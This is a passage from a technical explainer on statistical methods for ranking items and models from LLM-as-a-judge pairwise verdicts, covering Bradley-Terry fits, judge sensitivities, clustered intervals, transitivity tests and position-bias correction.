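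Deterministic judges make separation likely. If the items are single responses and the judge always repeats its verdict on a pair, asking 20 times turns one verdict into a record of 20 to 0 without adding information. The evaluator should keep one verdict for each pair in each presentation order.

If those verdicts never contradict one another, they determine the order of the responses but not the distances between them. When some do, the fitted scores are finite, and a fitted probability of 0.73 means that the higher-scored response wins in about 73% of pairs with a score gap of about 1. It does not mean that the response would win 73% of the time if someone repeated the same query. The "noise" here is the extent to which the judge's verdicts don't fit a single scale.

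When the items are whole models, separation is less likely, because even a deterministic judge's verdicts vary from prompt to prompt.

### Several judges with one set of scores

To fit several judges together, the evaluator gives them shared scores and gives each judge k its own sensitivity γ_k = 1/T_k:

P_k(i over j) = σ(γ_k(s_i − s_j))

The log-likelihood adds up the contributions of all the judges, and the equation for item i becomes

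Σ_k γ_k Σ_j [ c_ij^(k) − n_ij^(k) σ(γ_k(s_i − s_j)) ] = 0

where the superscript marks the verdicts of judge k. Each judge's wins now carry the factor γ_k. If every judge compares every pair equally often, the shared scores rank the items by their weighted number of wins, with the sensitivities as weights. A judge with twice the sensitivity gets twice the vote.

The equation for γ_k compares judge k's verdicts with the shared scores. If the judge sides with the higher-scored item more often than the current γ_k predicts, especially when the scores are far apart, the fit raises γ_k, the judge's sensitivity. The scores and sensitivities influence each other, and the log-likelihood can have more than one peak, so it is sensible to run the fit from several starting points.

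Liu and colleagues fix the common scale by setting one reference judge's sensitivity to 1, while Xu and colleagues make the logarithms of the sensitivities sum to zero. Under either convention, the same sensitivity value can mean different things in different fits. To compare judges across fits, Liu and colleagues multiply each sensitivity by the root mean square of the scores, which removes the arbitrary scale.

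A judge whose verdicts always follow the shared order has no finite best-fitting sensitivity, and without a penalty that judge can dominate the panel. A judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the shared order, or oppose it, gets a fitted sensitivity near zero. Strong position bias also lowers fitted sensitivity, so a low value doesn't prove that a judge can't recognize quality.

### BT-sigma

Qian and colleagues built a soft version of this model called BT-sigma, in which each judge has a parameter that plays the role of T. They fitted it without human labels and then compared the rankings with human scores on three datasets:

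- SummEval, the set of news summaries, with human scores for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance
- Topical-Chat, with 60 conversations and six candidate replies to each, also scored on four criteria
- NovelEval, which concerns the relevance of passages to 21 questions

Eight open-weight models with roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters, all released by 2024, judged every pair in both orders. Qian and colleagues averaged the results from the two orders before fitting any Bradley-Terry model.

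One baseline averages each item's probability of winning. Another, Crowd-BT, treats each judge as a mixture of a skilled judge and a random one. A third uses temperature scaling, which divides each judge's log-odds by a number chosen to make its probabilities match human labels. Qian and colleagues chose those numbers using the evaluation data, which gave this baseline an advantage. The table shows the average Spearman correlation with human scores.

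| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of winning | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Hard Bradley-Terry | 0.473 | 0.573 |
| Soft Bradley-Terry | 0.494 | 0.585 |
| Soft, after temperature scaling on human labels | 0.502 | 0.584 |
| Crowd-BT | 0.484 | not reported |
| BT-sigma | 0.505 | 0.599 |
| BT-sigma, separate T for each criterion | 0.506 | 0.600 |
| BT-sigma fitted to votes | 0.483 | 0.602 |

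Soft Bradley-Terry probably outperformed plain averaging in Qian and colleagues' data because the Bradley-Terry fits used probabilities averaged over both orders, while the formula for the plain average uses the raw ones. Qian and colleagues attribute the gain to soft Bradley-Terry's single consistent scale, but that can't be the reason here. Every item met every other equally often, so a soft fit must rank the items exactly as their average probabilities do, provided both use the same probabilities.

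Separate temperatures therefore improved the correlation by 0.011 on SummEval and 0.014 on Topical-Chat, measured as the difference between BT-sigma and soft Bradley-Terry. Most of the SummEval gain came from coherence, where the correlation rose from 0.539 to 0.574, while consistency fell slightly. Qian and colleagues tested significance only against plain averaging, so it is unclear whether these small gains would hold up on new data. BT-sigma also did better than temperature scaling, by 0.003 on SummEval and 0.015 on Topical-Chat, even though that method had access to human labels.

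On NovelEval, BT-sigma reached 0.469, compared with 0.453 for soft Bradley-Terry. This is weak evidence, because Qian and colleagues kept only 7 of the 21 questions, dropping those on which the judges' rankings had almost no correlation with human rankings.

The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better. With a soft fit, Gemma-2-9B alone scored 0.504 on SummEval, almost the same as BT-sigma with all eight judges. On Topical-Chat, it scored 0.637 with a hard fit, well above every panel method. An evaluator with enough human labels to identify the best judge may get better results by using that judge alone.

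Without labels, the fitted sensitivities give some indication of which judge that is. Their Spearman correlation with the judges' individual performance was 0.857 on SummEval but 0.595 on Topical-Chat. With eight judges, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least that strong about one time in eight. The sensitivities were much more closely related to how rarely a judge produced cycles, with correlations of 0.952 and 0.905. They mainly measure consistency, so they cannot be used to detect a bias that most of the panel shares, as Qian and colleagues acknowledge.

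### Judge-aware ranking

Xu and colleagues applied the same idea to votes to rank whole models. They collected about 10,000 verdicts on each of three public datasets (MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena and UltraFeedback) and 36,000 on a new dataset with 45 models. The panels had 10 to 20 judges, ranging from 7-billion-parameter models to much larger ones such as Kimi K2, all run at a decoding temperature of zero. The main baseline was an ordinary Bradley-Terry model that weights all judges equally.

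The clearest comparison with people used 20 models from Chatbot Arena. The judge-aware ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.9955 with a ranking fitted to human votes, and the unweighted one had 0.9699. The sum of squared rank differences was 6 for the judge-aware ranking, which three swaps between neighbors could produce, and 40 for the unweighted one.

The judge-aware fit also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, where most observers at the time would have put it. But its lead over Claude-v1 was only 0.003, and their confidence intervals overlapped almost completely. Xu and colleagues report no interval for the difference between the two correlations.

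Other checks were less demanding. On MT-Bench, both methods ranked five models in the same order as the published scores, but those models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4 and were easy to tell apart. On UltraFeedback, the fitted scores rose with ratings for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following.

Xu and colleagues also built a panel of six weaker and two stronger judges. The fitted sensitivities ranged from 0.046 to 3.511, so one verdict from the most sensitive judge counted as much as 76 from the least sensitive. The two judges they had picked in advance as strong had the highest sensitivities. Weighting the judges raised the Spearman correlation with a reference ranking from 0.832 to 0.921. However, the reference ranking came from fitting the judge-aware model to all the data, which favors that method.

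Xu and colleagues varied the size of the panel and found that adding judges helped only if there were enough verdicts for each judge. With few verdicts in total, spreading them over more judges could make the ranking worse, because each judge's sensitivity was then estimated from too little data.

In their simulations with data generated from the judge-aware model, that model's 95% intervals contained the true scores about 95% of the time. The unweighted model, which ignores differences between judges, had intervals that contained the true scores less often. More data made this worse, because the intervals shrank around biased estimates.

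Xu and colleagues also report narrower intervals for the judge-aware model on real data, with an average width of 0.185 compared with 0.211 on the new dataset. But the two fits use different scales, so the narrower intervals are not evidence of greater precision. As a share of the distance between the top and bottom scores, the judge-aware intervals are slightly wider on the new dataset, at 10.1% compared with 9.5%, and wider on Chatbot Arena, at 20% compared with 14%.

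### Confidence intervals when verdicts share a prompt

The ordinary calculation starts from the information matrix

H = Σ_t p_t(1 − p_t) x_t x_tᵀ

where t runs over the verdicts, x_t is the row of +1, −1 and zeros, and p_t is the fitted probability. After the evaluator has fixed one score, the inverse of H estimates the variances and covariances of the others. In the worked example it gives these 95% intervals:

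| Gap | Estimate | Ordinary 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A − B | 0.92 | 0.11 to 1.74 |
| B − C | 0.69 | −0.10 to 1.48 |
| A − C | 1.61 | 0.73 to 2.50 |

Sixty verdicts are thus not enough to settle the order of B and C, even if all are independent, and often they aren't. Several judges may read the same two responses, and if one response contains an obvious mistake, most of them will vote against it. Their verdicts then repeat much of the same information, but the ordinary formula treats them as independent.

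If each prompt supplies m verdicts on the same pair and their errors have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five verdicts per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, which makes the interval about 1.5 times as wide. The interval for the gap between A and B would then run from −0.29 to 2.13, which includes zero.

The new dataset of Xu and colleagues is an extreme case. Liu and colleagues reanalyzed it and found that each of its 990 pairs of models was compared on only one question. The 36,000 verdicts therefore cover 990 questions, with about 36 verdicts on each. A correlation of 0.1 between verdicts on the same question would make the correct intervals about twice as wide as intervals that assume independence, as those published by Xu and colleagues do.

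Clustered intervals deal with this by treating the prompt as the independent unit. For each prompt g, the evaluator adds up the residuals of all its verdicts:

Ψ_g = Σ_{t in g} (y_t − p_t) x_t

Here y_t is 1 if the item marked +1 won, 0 if it lost and 0.5 for a tie. If the errors within a prompt point the same way, these sums are large, and if they are independent, they partly cancel. With G prompts and Ψ̄ as the average of the sums, the covariance matrix of the scores is

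H⁻¹ V H⁻¹, where V = G/(G − 1) Σ_g (Ψ_g − Ψ̄)(Ψ_g − Ψ̄)ᵀ

The variance of the gap between two scores is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, and applying σ to its endpoints gives an interval for the win probability. When the fit also estimates sensitivities, x_t becomes the derivative of the log-odds with respect to all the parameters, and H gains an extra term because the log-odds are no longer linear in them.

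A bootstrap gives much the same result with less algebra. The evaluator draws G prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the verdicts on each, refits the model, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the fitted gaps. Some samples will have separated items, so every refit should use the same penalty as the original fit.

Liu and colleagues tested the clustered formula in a simulation with eight models and five judges. All five judges compared the same two responses on each prompt. The judges had position, length and model-family biases, and their errors within a prompt were correlated. The simulation used sample sizes from 1,000 to 10,000 verdicts, with 100 datasets at each size. Across these sizes, the clustered 95% intervals for win probabilities contained the true value 94.4% to 95.2% of the time, compared with 82.8% to 84.1% for intervals that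 treated the verdicts as independent. The latter would have had to be about 1.4 times as wide to reach 95%.

Those results depend on a model that included every bias in the simulation. When Liu and colleagues left the biases out of the model but kept the clustering, coverage fell from 55.3% with 1,000 verdicts to 36.3% with 10,000, because clustering corrects an interval's width but not its center.

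The method also needs many prompts, since it estimates the variation from differences between them.

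## Testing whether the model predicts new verdicts

Software will fit Bradley-Terry scores to any set of verdicts, even random ones. The evaluator tests whether the scores describe the judge by fitting them to part of the data and using them to predict the rest.

### Accuracy and log loss

Accuracy is the share of held-out verdicts that went to the item with the higher score. It ignores how confident each prediction was, which held-out log loss takes into account. Let p_t be the predicted probability that the first item wins comparison t, and let y_t be 1 if it won and 0 if it lost. Over N held-out verdicts,

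loss = −(1/N) Σ_t [ y_t log p_t + (1 − y_t) log(1 − p_t) ]

Suppose a judge prefers A to B 70% of the time. Over many new verdicts on this pair, different predictions would do as follows:

| Predicted probability for A | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (coin flip) | 50% | 0.693 |
| 0.60 | 70% | 0.632 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 0.611 |
| 0.95 | 70% | 0.935 |

The last three predictions are equally accurate, but the overconfident one has a worse log loss than a coin flip. Even the correct probability only lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.611, so differences between competing models are usually small. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, the evaluator can compute it for each prompt and bootstrap over prompts.

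If the fitted gap between two items is infinite, a single upset in the held-out verdicts makes the log loss infinite. The fit therefore needs a penalty, and the evaluator should choose its size without looking at those verdicts.

### Which verdicts to hold out

Holding out verdicts at random is the easiest test to pass, because correlated verdicts on the same prompt end up in both the fitting data and the test data. Holding out whole prompts avoids this and shows whether the scores carry over to new prompts, as leaderboard scores must.

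Holding out whole pairs is a harder test of the single scale. If the fit excludes every comparison of A with C, the model has to predict that pair's verdicts from how A and C did against other items. When the items are single responses, this is the only useful split, because responses to a new prompt have no scores yet. Both presentation orders of a pair must be on the same side of the split, and the remaining comparisons must still link all the items.

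Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used several of these splits on 1.8 million human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. They also fitted more flexible choice models, some with four extra parameters per language model. Across all held-out votes, the flexible models lowered the log loss by at most 0.0002 compared with Bradley-Terry, and they did worse than Bradley-Terry on pairs absent from the training data. Another test used earlier votes to predict later ones. With a language-model judge, that split can also reveal whether the provider has changed the judge.

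### Baselines and a ceiling

Assigning equal probability to every outcome gives a log loss of 0.693 with two outcomes, or 1.099 if ties are a third. Bradley-Terry with ties had a loss of about 1.05 on the Arena votes. A model can thus rank items well and still leave most single verdicts uncertain.

A tougher baseline predicts each pair's new verdicts from that pair's raw win rate in the training data, after adding half a win to each side so that no prediction is 0 or 1. It cannot work for unseen pairs, but it has an advantage on new prompts because the win rates do not have to fit a single scale. If there are many verdicts per pair and raw win rates predict clearly better than Bradley-Terry, the single scale is losing information. With only a few verdicts per pair, Bradley-Terry should usually predict better because it also uses verdicts on other pairs.

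The judge's consistency limits how accurate any model can be. At the average flip rate of 13.6% in Yagubyan's experiment, no model could have predicted more than 86.4% of the verdicts. The rate at which two repeats agree, about 76% in that case, understates this limit.

For whole models, the practical ceiling on predictive accuracy is even lower. Suppose one model's responses win on 70% of prompts, and the judge always gives the same verdict when a comparison is repeated. The judge then agrees with itself every time, but a score gap gives the same prediction for every prompt, so it can be right only 70% of the time.

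### Calibration

A calibrated model's predictions match the observed frequencies. The favorite should win about 75% of the held-out comparisons in which the model gives it a 70% to 80% chance. The expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed rates across such groups, weighted by group size. Qian and colleagues minimized this error when they fitted temperatures to human labels.

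When there is less data, a calibration slope is a more stable measure. To estimate it, the evaluator runs a logistic regression of the held-out verdicts on the predicted log-odds, without an intercept. A slope of 1 means good calibration. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close to even odds, and a slope below 1 means they are overconfident.

Calibration can be good overall but poor for the comparisons that matter most. Bakshi and colleagues found a calibration slope of 1.09 on held-out votes between related models, such as two versions or two sizes of the same model. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. A correction reduced the slope to 1.04 but lowered the log loss on these votes by only about 0.0003. Log loss is thus a poor way to detect this kind of error, and it is useful to check calibration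 separately for important groups of pairs.

A developer checking whether a new version beats the old one should therefore compare them directly. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, the estimated win rate was still off by 2.5 percentage points no matter how many votes against other opponents were used. About 260 direct votes brought the error to 3 points, so getting it below 2.5 would take roughly 400. These results come from human voters, and a language-model judge may treat related models differently.

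### Whether log-odds add up

The rule that odds multiply gives a test that needs no fitted scores. On the log-odds scale, the rule becomes

log-odds(A over C) = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C)

In the earlier worked fit, with 20 verdicts per pair, the two sides differed by about 0.27, with a standard error of 0.92, so the difference is no evidence against the model. If the true difference were 0.27, reaching two standard errors would take almost 950 verdicts per pair. Testing one triple at a time is therefore rarely worthwhile.

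Pooling many triples is more efficient. For each pair of models, Bakshi and colleagues compared the direct log-odds with those implied by results against at least three shared opponents. If log-odds are additive, regressing the direct values on the implied ones gives a slope of 1. The slope was 0.99 for unrelated models, 1.10 for models from the same lab, 1.23 for different sizes of one generation and 1.28 for versions of one model.

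Related models probably succeed and fail on many of the same prompts. In the random-utility model, they share part of their noise, which cancels when a judge compares them. Verdicts on such pairs then have a lower effective temperature than verdicts on pairs of unrelated models, and a choice model with a single temperature T cannot reproduce that difference.

### Circular triads

Three items whose verdicts form a cycle are a circular triad. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed in 1940 to measure a judge's consistency by counting them. Their method needs one winner for every pair. If item i wins s_i of its comparisons among n items, the number of circular triads is

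d = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ_i s_i(s_i − 1)/2

The first term counts all possible triples. The second counts the triples in which one item beats both others, and these are exactly the ones without a cycle. The coefficient of consistency compares d with its maximum:

ζ = 1 − 24d/(n³ − n) for odd n, and ζ = 1 − 24d/(n³ − 4n) for even n

Suppose A beats all four other items, B beats C and D, C beats D and E, D beats E, and E beats B. The win counts are 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1. Of the 10 triples, 6 + 1 + 1 = 8 have no cycle, which leaves two circular triads, BCE and BDE. The coefficient is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

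Reversing E's win over B would remove both cycles. The cycles also don't affect A, which is clearly the best item. The coefficient alone shows neither fact, so an evaluator should also look at which items the cycles involve.

A value of 0.6 can also be close to chance. A judge that flips a coin makes a quarter of all triples circular on average, which gives an average ζ of 0.5 for five items but only 0.09 for 30. If the judge compared only some pairs, chosen at random, the share of circular triples among those fully compared is still an unbiased estimate of the overall share.

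### What studies of judges have found

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two older OpenAI models as judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of about 800 instructions. For each set of three models, the judges compared the responses in pairs, in both orders. The researchers averaged the resulting probabilities and counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0% of instructions gave inconsistent verdicts when the three models were far apart in quality and 8.5% when they were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rates were 21% to 23% however far apart the models were.

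Most of these cases were not cycles. The count includes patterns such as a tie between A and B, a tie between B and C, and a win for A over C. Bradley-Terry allows this pattern because two near-ties can add up to a slight preference. If A beats B with probability 0.52 and B beats C with probability 0.52, the model implies that A beats C with probability 0.54. Without the tie category, the rates fell to between 0.3% and 2.9% for GPT-4-Turbo and between 1.1% and 2.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

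The effect on rankings depended on how the researchers built them. AlpacaEval ranks models by their win rates against a single baseline model. Xu, Ruis and colleagues used each of 20 models as the baseline in turn, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings, and on average two rankings agreed on 61% of positions. GPT-4o ranked just above GPT-4-Turbo when the baseline was Llama 3 70B, but below it when the baseline was Claude 3 Opus.

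These changes don't all come from inconsistent preferences. GPT-4o led Llama 3 70B by one percentage point, which chance could easily produce. GPT-4-Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time. The expected rate was 68%, because GPT-4-Turbo was even with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. The difference in log-odds is 0.19, with a standard error of about 0.13 if every instruction supplied one independent vote per pair.

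Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley-Terry scores removes the dependence on one baseline. It also raised the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena's human rankings from 0.814 to 0.854. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found no cycles among the 20 models when they averaged over all instructions, but one appeared when they used a single verdict in a random order for each comparison.

In *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), three small open-weight models judged which of two homeless households was more vulnerable, or which of two emergency patients needed care first. Across four datasets with 325 to 698 cases each, ζ ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, so between 1.8% and 5.2% of triples were circular.

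Pokharel and colleagues also checked whether two runs, each on a random 40% of pairs, produced the same ranking. Llama had the highest ζ on all four datasets, while Qwen had the highest agreement between runs, measured by Kendall correlation. For families seeking housing, Llama had a ζ of 0.87 and an agreement of 0.88, compared with 0.79 and 0.93 for Qwen. On two of the other datasets, though, Qwen's lead in agreement was less than 0.003.

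The title's question is partly about accuracy, which Pokharel and colleagues tested only on simulated verdicts. Rankings with a higher ζ were closer to the true order because random noise was the simulation's only source of error. A real judge that always prefers the longer response would have a perfect ζ of 1, even if the longer responses were worse.

They also argue that real judges don't behave like a Bradley-Terry model. In their simulations with equally spaced scores, the share of circular triads falls rapidly as the number of items grows. In the real data, it stayed about the same whether they used 10% of the cases or nearly all of them. But each item added to the simulation extends the range of scores, which makes most triples easy to rank. A random subset of real cases covers much the same range as the full set, so the expected share would stay constant under Bradley-Terry too. A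 better test would simulate verdicts from the fitted scores and check whether the real data contain more cycles than the simulations.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence on accuracy. Thirteen judges compared every pair of six answers to each of 650 questions, in both orders. In an easy set, the answers came from six models of very different ability, and in a hard set they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers measured how often a verdict changed with the order, and how many of the 30 verdicts per question would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed.

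| Judge | Pairs that changed with order, easy set | Same, hard set | Changes needed per question, easy set | Same, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 3.4 | 8.9 |

Less consistent judges also made more errors. Across the 13 judges, the number of changes needed had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with the error rate on questions with known answers. However, the group includes both weak and strong models, so general ability could explain both the inconsistency and the errors.

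Order effects account for almost all of the changes in the table. A pair whose verdict depends on the order needs at least one change. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, 25% of the 15 pairs were order-dependent, which accounts for at least 3.75 of the 4.1 changes per question. Contradictions between different pairs added only about 0.3.

### Noise or several criteria

Cycles may be noise between items of nearly equal quality. Bradley-Terry itself predicts many of them. If three responses have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the judge gives one independent verdict on each pair, the verdicts form a cycle 21% of the time.

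The other explanation is that the judge uses several criteria. Suppose it prefers whichever response is better on at least two of three criteria, and the responses rank as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Caution | C | A | B |

Suppose A beats B on accuracy and caution, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and caution. A judge that prefers whichever answer wins on more criteria would repeat this cycle every time, even without noise. If the judge instead gave each criterion a fixed weight and added up the weighted scores, its preferences would fit on a single scale and could not form a cycle.

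Feng and colleagues suggest that judges also change their criteria from pair to pair, which they call situational preference. To test this, they had judges write one set of criteria per question and use it for every pair. The share of verdicts that changed when the two answers were swapped fell by 16.1%, and the number of changes needed for a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%. This fits their explanation, but most of the inconsistency remained. The written criteria may also have reduced inconsistency by making judges read more carefully, even if their standards had not been shifting.

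The results of Xu, Ruis and colleagues mostly point to noise. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, inconsistencies were more common between similar models, and cycles disappeared when they averaged over many instructions. For three closely matched models, all three verdicts were the same in both orders on 217 instructions, and the verdicts were inconsistent on only one of those instructions. That comparison favors the noise explanation somewhat, because verdicts that stay the same when the order changes tend to involve clearer differences.

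One of their results is harder to explain as noise between similar items. Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason in writing made its verdicts depend less on order, but the number of instructions with inconsistent verdicts rose from 68 to 153. The judge may have stressed different criteria in each written argument.

An evaluator can separate the two explanations by asking for repeated, independent verdicts on the same three responses. Under Bradley-Terry, the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is exactly as likely as its reverse, because the log-odds around the loop add up to zero. If cycles consistently favor one direction, noise around a single scale cannot explain them. In that case, separate comparisons and scores for each criterion make more sense than a single overall score.

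For rankings of whole models over many prompts, noise is the better explanation so far, and a single scale is usually adequate. The evidence is more limited for single responses of similar quality, where averaging over prompts cannot help.

### From pairs to larger sets

Good predictions for pairs do not guarantee good predictions for choices among more items. The most direct test of this used language models as booking agents rather than judges. In *PriceBench* (2026), Kireyev had the models choose hotels in New York and used their choices between two hotels to estimate how much weight each model gave to price, review score and other features. He then used these weights to predict the choices of five models in 300 new tasks with five hotels each.

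The judges chose the hotel with the highest predicted score in 42% to 52% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. They chose one of the top two in 66% to 84% of cases, compared with 40% by chance. So the pairwise weights carried over to some extent, but these figures test only the predicted order of the options, not their probabilities. When Kireyev refitted the weights on the five-way choices, the weight on the logarithm of price shrank from 5.7 to 3.5 for Gemma 2 9B and grew from 1.6 to 2.6 for Qwen3 4B. Probabilities based on the pairwise weights would therefore have been inaccurate for both models.

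Bakshi and colleagues tested Luce's axiom, which implies that a judge's odds of picking one answer over another don't depend on the third answer. Eight models answered 200 prompts, and four judges, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, picked the best of two or three answers. The researchers paired an answer from one model with one from an unrelated model, then added a third from either a close relative of the first model or another unrelated model of similar strength.

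Adding the relative raised the log-odds of the unrelated answer over the first by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). The relative took votes mainly from the model it resembled, as the red bus did in the commuting example. The effect is small and would raise a 50% chance to about 52.5%. The average shift within single prompts was only 0.03, with an interval that included zero, though two of the four judges showed a clear effect. Part of the overall shift probably arises because related models do well on the same prompts.

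A judge's temperature may also differ between pairs and longer lists, but there is little evidence on this. Published estimates of judges' temperatures seem to come almost entirely from Bradley-Terry models with a sensitivity for each judge, such as those of Qian and colleagues and Xu and colleagues. No published work seems to fit a Plackett-Luce model with an explicit temperature to judges' choices from larger sets. Bakshi and colleagues come closest. In their model, the scores for choices among three answers have a free multiplier, which equals the temperature for pairs divided by the temperature for triples. To predict choices from lists, an evaluator can estimate this multiplier from some list verdicts instead of assuming that it is 1.

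## Measuring and correcting position bias

When a judge compares the same two responses in both orders and can't declare a tie, it picks either the same response twice or the same position twice. If it picks the same position twice, its verdict depended on the order. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) used this test and found that most judges favored the first position.

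### Counting verdicts that follow the slot

The twelve judges in *PRIMEAPE* picked the first slot in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in both orders for 4.2%. They kept the same verdict after the swap in only 64.8%. The other 16% presumably had a tie in one of the two orders. All of these figures are worth reporting, because a judge with no overall preference for either slot can still give unstable verdicts.

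A verdict can change after the two responses are swapped because of random noise, without any position bias. A judge that flips a coin picks the same slot both times in half of all comparisons, but these cases are split evenly between the first slot and the second. One way to account for this noise is to repeat some queries without swapping. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, did this for 439 pairs of responses. They took the share of verdicts that changed after a swap and subtracted the share that changed when they repeated the query in the same order.

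Position bias was at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five language models from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. For two older judges, it was higher, at 37 in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 in 100 for GPT-4o. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which are cheaper judges that return a probability for each answer without writing any text. All eight had a position bias, of up to 24 verdicts in 100. Every prompt had told the judge to ignore the order, so that instruction is not enough to remove the bias.

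Some fairly recent language models still show strong position bias on some tasks. On the news summaries in *BayesJudge*, Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the summaries for 908 pairs. It picked the second slot in both orders for 794 of those pairs and the first slot for only one. Evaluators should therefore measure their judge's position bias on their own task.

The measured bias also depends on how the evaluator reads the verdict. Some evaluators take it from the probabilities of the judge's first token, to avoid generating a full answer. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen3 judges did not begin their answer with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. On these pairs, a verdict taken from the first token mostly favors the response shown first. In a pooled set of 924 such pairs, 89.7% of first-token verdicts changed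 with the order, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote out its answer. The two methods differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions, so an accuracy check would probably have missed the problem.

### An order term in the model

The share of verdicts that change depends on how close the responses are in quality, not only on the judge. An order term separates the two influences. It is a number β that the evaluator adds to the Bradley-Terry log-odds:

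log-odds(first slot over second) = (s_first − s_second)/T + β

A positive β favors the first slot and a negative one the second. If the two responses are equally good, the judge picks the first with probability σ(β). Its net first-slot preference D is the difference between its chances of picking the first and the second slot in that case:

D = σ(β) − σ(−β) = tanh(β/2)

D ranges from −1 for a judge that always picks the second response to 1 for one that always picks the first. A judge that picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time has β = log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 and D = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

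Take a judge with β = 1 and T = 1. If the responses are equally good, it picks the first slot twice more often than the second slot twice, by 46 percentage points. With a score gap of 2, the difference is only 22 points, although the judge's bias is the same. The ratio of the two rates does not depend on the gap. If the verdicts in the two orders are independent, the ratio is always exp(2β), so two counts are enough for an estimate:

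β ≈ ½ log(n_first / n_second)

Here n_first is the number of pairs on which the judge picked the first slot both times, and n_second is the same for the second slot. The rates in *PRIMEAPE* give β = 0.64 and D = 0.31, though these are rough averages over twelve judges with different biases.

Two small changes to the logistic regression described earlier let it estimate β together with the scores. The +1 in each row now always marks the response in the first slot, and the regression gets an intercept, which is β. With several judges, each gets its own intercept. Fathullah and Gales call this term a "home advantage", as in sports, and estimate it by maximum likelihood.

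*Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* estimates the position bias β by taking the log-odds of the average probability that the judge gives to the first slot. This shortcut works well only if the responses are of similar quality. With β = 1 and score gaps of 2 in either direction, the average probability is 0.61 and the estimate is 0.45 instead of 1.

An order term also has a confidence interval. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot answers, reports order terms for eight judges under two conditions. GPT-5.4 was the only judge whose intervals included zero under both. Most of the others favored the version shown second.

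### When the data can determine β

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that an evaluator can estimate β if the comparisons connect all the items and the judge saw at least one pair in both orders. Suppose the log-odds for A over B are 1.5 when A comes first and −0.5 when it comes second. The average, 0.5, is the part that comes from quality, and half the difference, 1.0, is β. The evaluator can then subtract the effect of β from every other comparison, including those the judge saw in only one order.

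Swapped pairs are sufficient for estimating the position bias β, but not strictly necessary. Suppose the judge always sees A before B, B before C, and A before C. The log-odds for A over B and for B over C add up to the quality gap between A and C plus 2β, while the log-odds for A over C equal the same gap plus β, so subtracting the second from the first gives β. This assumes, however, that the judge's preferences fit on a single scale. If they don't, the misfit will look like position bias, a problem that swapped pairs avoid.

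Some common designs can't determine β. Suppose a developer always puts new models in the first slot and old ones in the second, and never compares two new models or two old ones. A preference for the first slot then has exactly the same effect on the verdicts as a higher score for every new model. The same problem arises when a developer compares every model only with one baseline that always takes the second slot.

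One swapped pair is enough in principle to estimate β, but the estimate can be imprecise. With 100 verdicts in each order and probabilities near one half, its standard error is about 0.14. Swapping many pairs also shows whether the bias is similar across them. Cai and colleagues found on three benchmarks that fits with order terms remained stable when only 5% of comparisons were swapped, while a pooled fit that ignored order became much worse.

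If a judge always picks the same slot, the best-fitting β is infinite and the fit needs a penalty, as it also does when an item never loses.

### Random order, both orders or an order term

Randomizing the order of the two items requires no extra queries, and over many comparisons the judge's position bias helps each item about as often as it hurts. However, any single verdict can still be due to that bias.

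The evaluator should balance the orders for each judge and each pair of items, because the orders can be equal in total but unbalanced for a particular judge or pair. Suppose two models are equally good, but one appears first 60% of the time. With β = 0.5, that model gains about 0.1 in log-odds, or 17 Elo points.

Swap-and-average means asking for every comparison in both orders. If p_ij is the probability that the judge picks i when i comes first, and p_ji the probability that it picks j when j comes first, the averaged probability for i is

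½ (p_ij + 1 − p_ji)

This removes the slot advantage from each pair, so it suits decisions about single pairs. It also shows which verdicts are unstable.

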